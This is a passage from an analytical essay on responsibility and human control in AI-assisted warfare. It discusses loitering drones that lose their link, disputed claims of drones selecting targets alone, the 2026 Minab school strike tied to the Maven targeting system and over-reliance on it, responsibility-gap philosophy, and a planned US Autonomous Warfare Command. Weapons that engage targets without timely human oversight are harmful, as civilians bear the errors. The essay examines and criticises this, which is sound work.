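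A person has chosen the target, so people have more control here than the word "autonomous" suggests, but they can lose that control before impact. If the link fails 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can call it off for the last 12 seconds. A van driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers 167 metres in that time and may reach a crowded street. The most useful limit for such a drone is that if it loses sight of the van in smoke, it should fly into open ground or disarm itself rather than look for another vehicle. This wastes some drones, so it is tempting to drop the limit when drones are scarce.

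Claims that drones in this war choose their own targets are less certain. In 2023 the makers of the Ukrainian Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. Ukraine's military intelligence says a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. A manufacturer has an interest in impressing buyers, and an intelligence service has an interest in making the enemy look dangerous, so neither claim shows how often this happens. There also seems to be no public count of how often guided drones have switched to the wrong target.

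In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the bombing of the school in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison with drones is fair to the extent that people trusted software to carry on from an earlier judgement. But a drone operator has usually seen the target on camera seconds earlier, whereas the judgement at Minab was years old.

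### The school in Minab

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press investigation found that at least one of them was American. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. There is no final death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, while Bloomberg puts the number at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

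Most of the details of how this happened come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database used for targeting.

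The officials said staff at Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and that the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in past wars. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it, for reasons that are unclear, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

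This is strong reporting that reliance on AI contributed to the attack, though it rests on anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry. It does not show that AI chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction and cites Centcom's commander as saying that humans made the final decisions about what to attack. A list on paper with the same wrong entry could have led to the same result. It is still unknown who approved the target, how long anyone looked at it, and how much the software's ranking influenced the decision.

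Officials also said fewer people were left to object. The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews, which included mapping the civilians in an area, had become routine but were not mandatory. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

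There was probably enough time for a simple check. If an analyst needs 30 minutes, which is a guess, to compare a site with recent images, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. The order for an overwhelming first day had compressed the schedule, but the school, unlike a mobile target, would still have been there after a check. A limit on the age of information, like the one in the hunt for SA-22s, would have required someone to look at the school again or take it off the list.

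A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these functions have already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could help. Both are good ideas, and a map check would take almost no effort. But staff who once wrongly expected the software to warn them will now have some reason to expect warnings, and may look even less carefully at targets it does not flag.

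### Who answers, for whom and to whom

Koch asks three questions about responsibility: who bears it, for whom, and to whom. People can bear it at many stages, from research and certification to preparing and carrying out a mission. A person making a decision is responsible for the people who depend on it, and Koch describes that relationship as one of care and trust. Afterwards, she must justify what she did to somebody with the authority to judge it.

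These questions are especially useful when a machine acts on an earlier decision, because the people involved made their choices at different times. For the remote carriers, the answers might be:

| | Designer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she answers for | Whether the scores and limits work as stated | The limits she accepted for this mission | Watching for the agreed warning signs and pausing in time |
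| For whom | The crews who rely on the scores, and anyone a wrong score might kill | The pilots, the crew and the villagers | The people in the area during her watch |
| To whom | The certifying authority and the ministry | Her superiors, a military court and, through the ministry, parliament | The commander and, if necessary, a court |

An operator cannot fairly answer for something she had no chance to stop. If she needs 20 seconds to judge a target and the system leaves her 16, whoever approved that arrangement is responsible for the launch. Koch's theory supports this, because he holds that responsibility makes sense only if a person assumes it freely. A sailor who is ordered to watch ten screens at once has hardly assumed it freely. The force should ask her beforehand whether she can supervise that many, and accept a refusal.

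The link between care and trust is harder to apply to the villagers. The pilots trust the commander, but the villagers never chose her and may support her enemy, and she still owes them care. They also have little access to the people who would judge her, nearly all of whom belong to her own state.

Minab shows what happens when a military has no one it must effectively answer to. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began its investigation in March, and by September, according to officials, it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, described a delay to a separate intelligence review. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, people familiar with the matter said in October that the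 Pentagon meant to withhold its investigation report until after the midterm elections. Defence bills in both chambers of Congress contained provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing *The Atlantic*, reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike, among other things.

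The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

### The responsibility gap and the crumple zone

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behavior. Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap".

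Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned that an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target, or a commander for choices the weapon made by itself. He also thought it pointless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it.

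Sparrow was writing about a weapon with far more freedom than the remote carriers. A force can also avoid the original form of Matthias's problem by not letting software learn during a mission. But freezing a neural network does not make it easy to predict, so part of the problem remains.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that people would blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. An operator with a 16-second veto could easily be blamed in the same way, because the log will record that she had the chance to press the button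 and did not.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that any gap comes from the choices of institutions and is not inherent in AI. Commanders have always delegated tasks without giving up responsibility. The US Navy, for example, holds a captain responsible for a collision even if she was asleep when it happened. Filler adds that people's decisions under stress are opaque too, and that software can leave a much better record of what a commander knew and which options she rejected. He notes that this record is only evidence, and that someone still has to use it to hold her to account. He also recognizes the danger Elish describes, since leaders who plead ignorance can push accountability down the ranks.

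### When everybody acted reasonably

Filler's reply works well when somebody was careless, but it is harder to apply when nobody was. Suppose the designers tested the carriers' software on thousands of vehicles and correctly reported that 2% of the targets above the threshold were wrong. The commander studied fresh images, found no civilians in the hills and authorised two hours. The operator had a manageable number of marks and no reason to pause. Then two electricians drove in to repair a power line. Their lorry had a crane and a powerful radio, which fooled all three sensors, and a carrier killed both of them.

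The log shows all this within the hour, but it shows nobody who deserves punishment. Command responsibility in international criminal law makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but nobody here has committed a crime. The navy's rule is stricter, and the commander could lose her post under it. But by Filler's account, navies remove captains who fail to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. She had built such an organisation, so dismissing her would make her the crumple zone.

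Command responsibility and records therefore close only part of the gap. The rest is a doubtful argument against AI, because a careful pilot might have made the same mistake about the same lorry, and few people would conclude that air forces should give up pilots. One important difference is that the ministry knew the system's error rate when it chose 98%, whereas no pilot knows her own.

The official who signed that figure cannot fairly be blamed for the two electricians in particular, but she can be asked why she chose 98% rather than 99.5%, whether anyone warned the power company, and what the ministry will do for the families. A state can pay compensation without finding anybody guilty. Before the first mission, a force should name the person who accepts the expected errors and tell them whom they will answer to, which would meet Koch's demand for a distinct "somebody".

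If the officials' account is right, people could have known that the building in Minab was a school, and one analyst had noticed the changes seven years earlier, so Matthias's gap does not explain why nobody has answered for Minab.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The United States is reorganising how it buys and uses autonomous systems, which will affect who is formally responsible for what. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems with a direct reporting line. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes.

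The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Under a memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs a law, but according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one.

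The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human control, although a one-page memo may not be the place for it. As of 2 December, the Pentagon seems to have published no rules on who will oversee the command. The Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, which includes reviews by senior officials, presumably applies.

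A single command could improve control, for example by using one log format so that a fault found in a Navy drone reaches the Army the same day. The memo also requires the services to create career fields for robotics, which should produce operators with more experience than people who move on after two years. But a command that must field weapons quickly will be tempted to treat a pause as a delay. If it buys the systems, judges the tests and reports on failures, the people who find a problem will work for the people whose deadline it threatens. The testers should therefore report to someone outside the command and have the power to ground a system.

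It is also unclear whether the new command will direct drones in battle or supply them to regional commands such as Centcom. If it supplies them, Centcom would set a mission's area and duration, while the new command would control the software and perhaps the certainty threshold. Each might then assume that the other had checked whether the threshold suits the area, as Centcom's staff assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence. Congress could require the Pentagon to name, before the first drones arrive, who sets each limit on each system and who may widen it.
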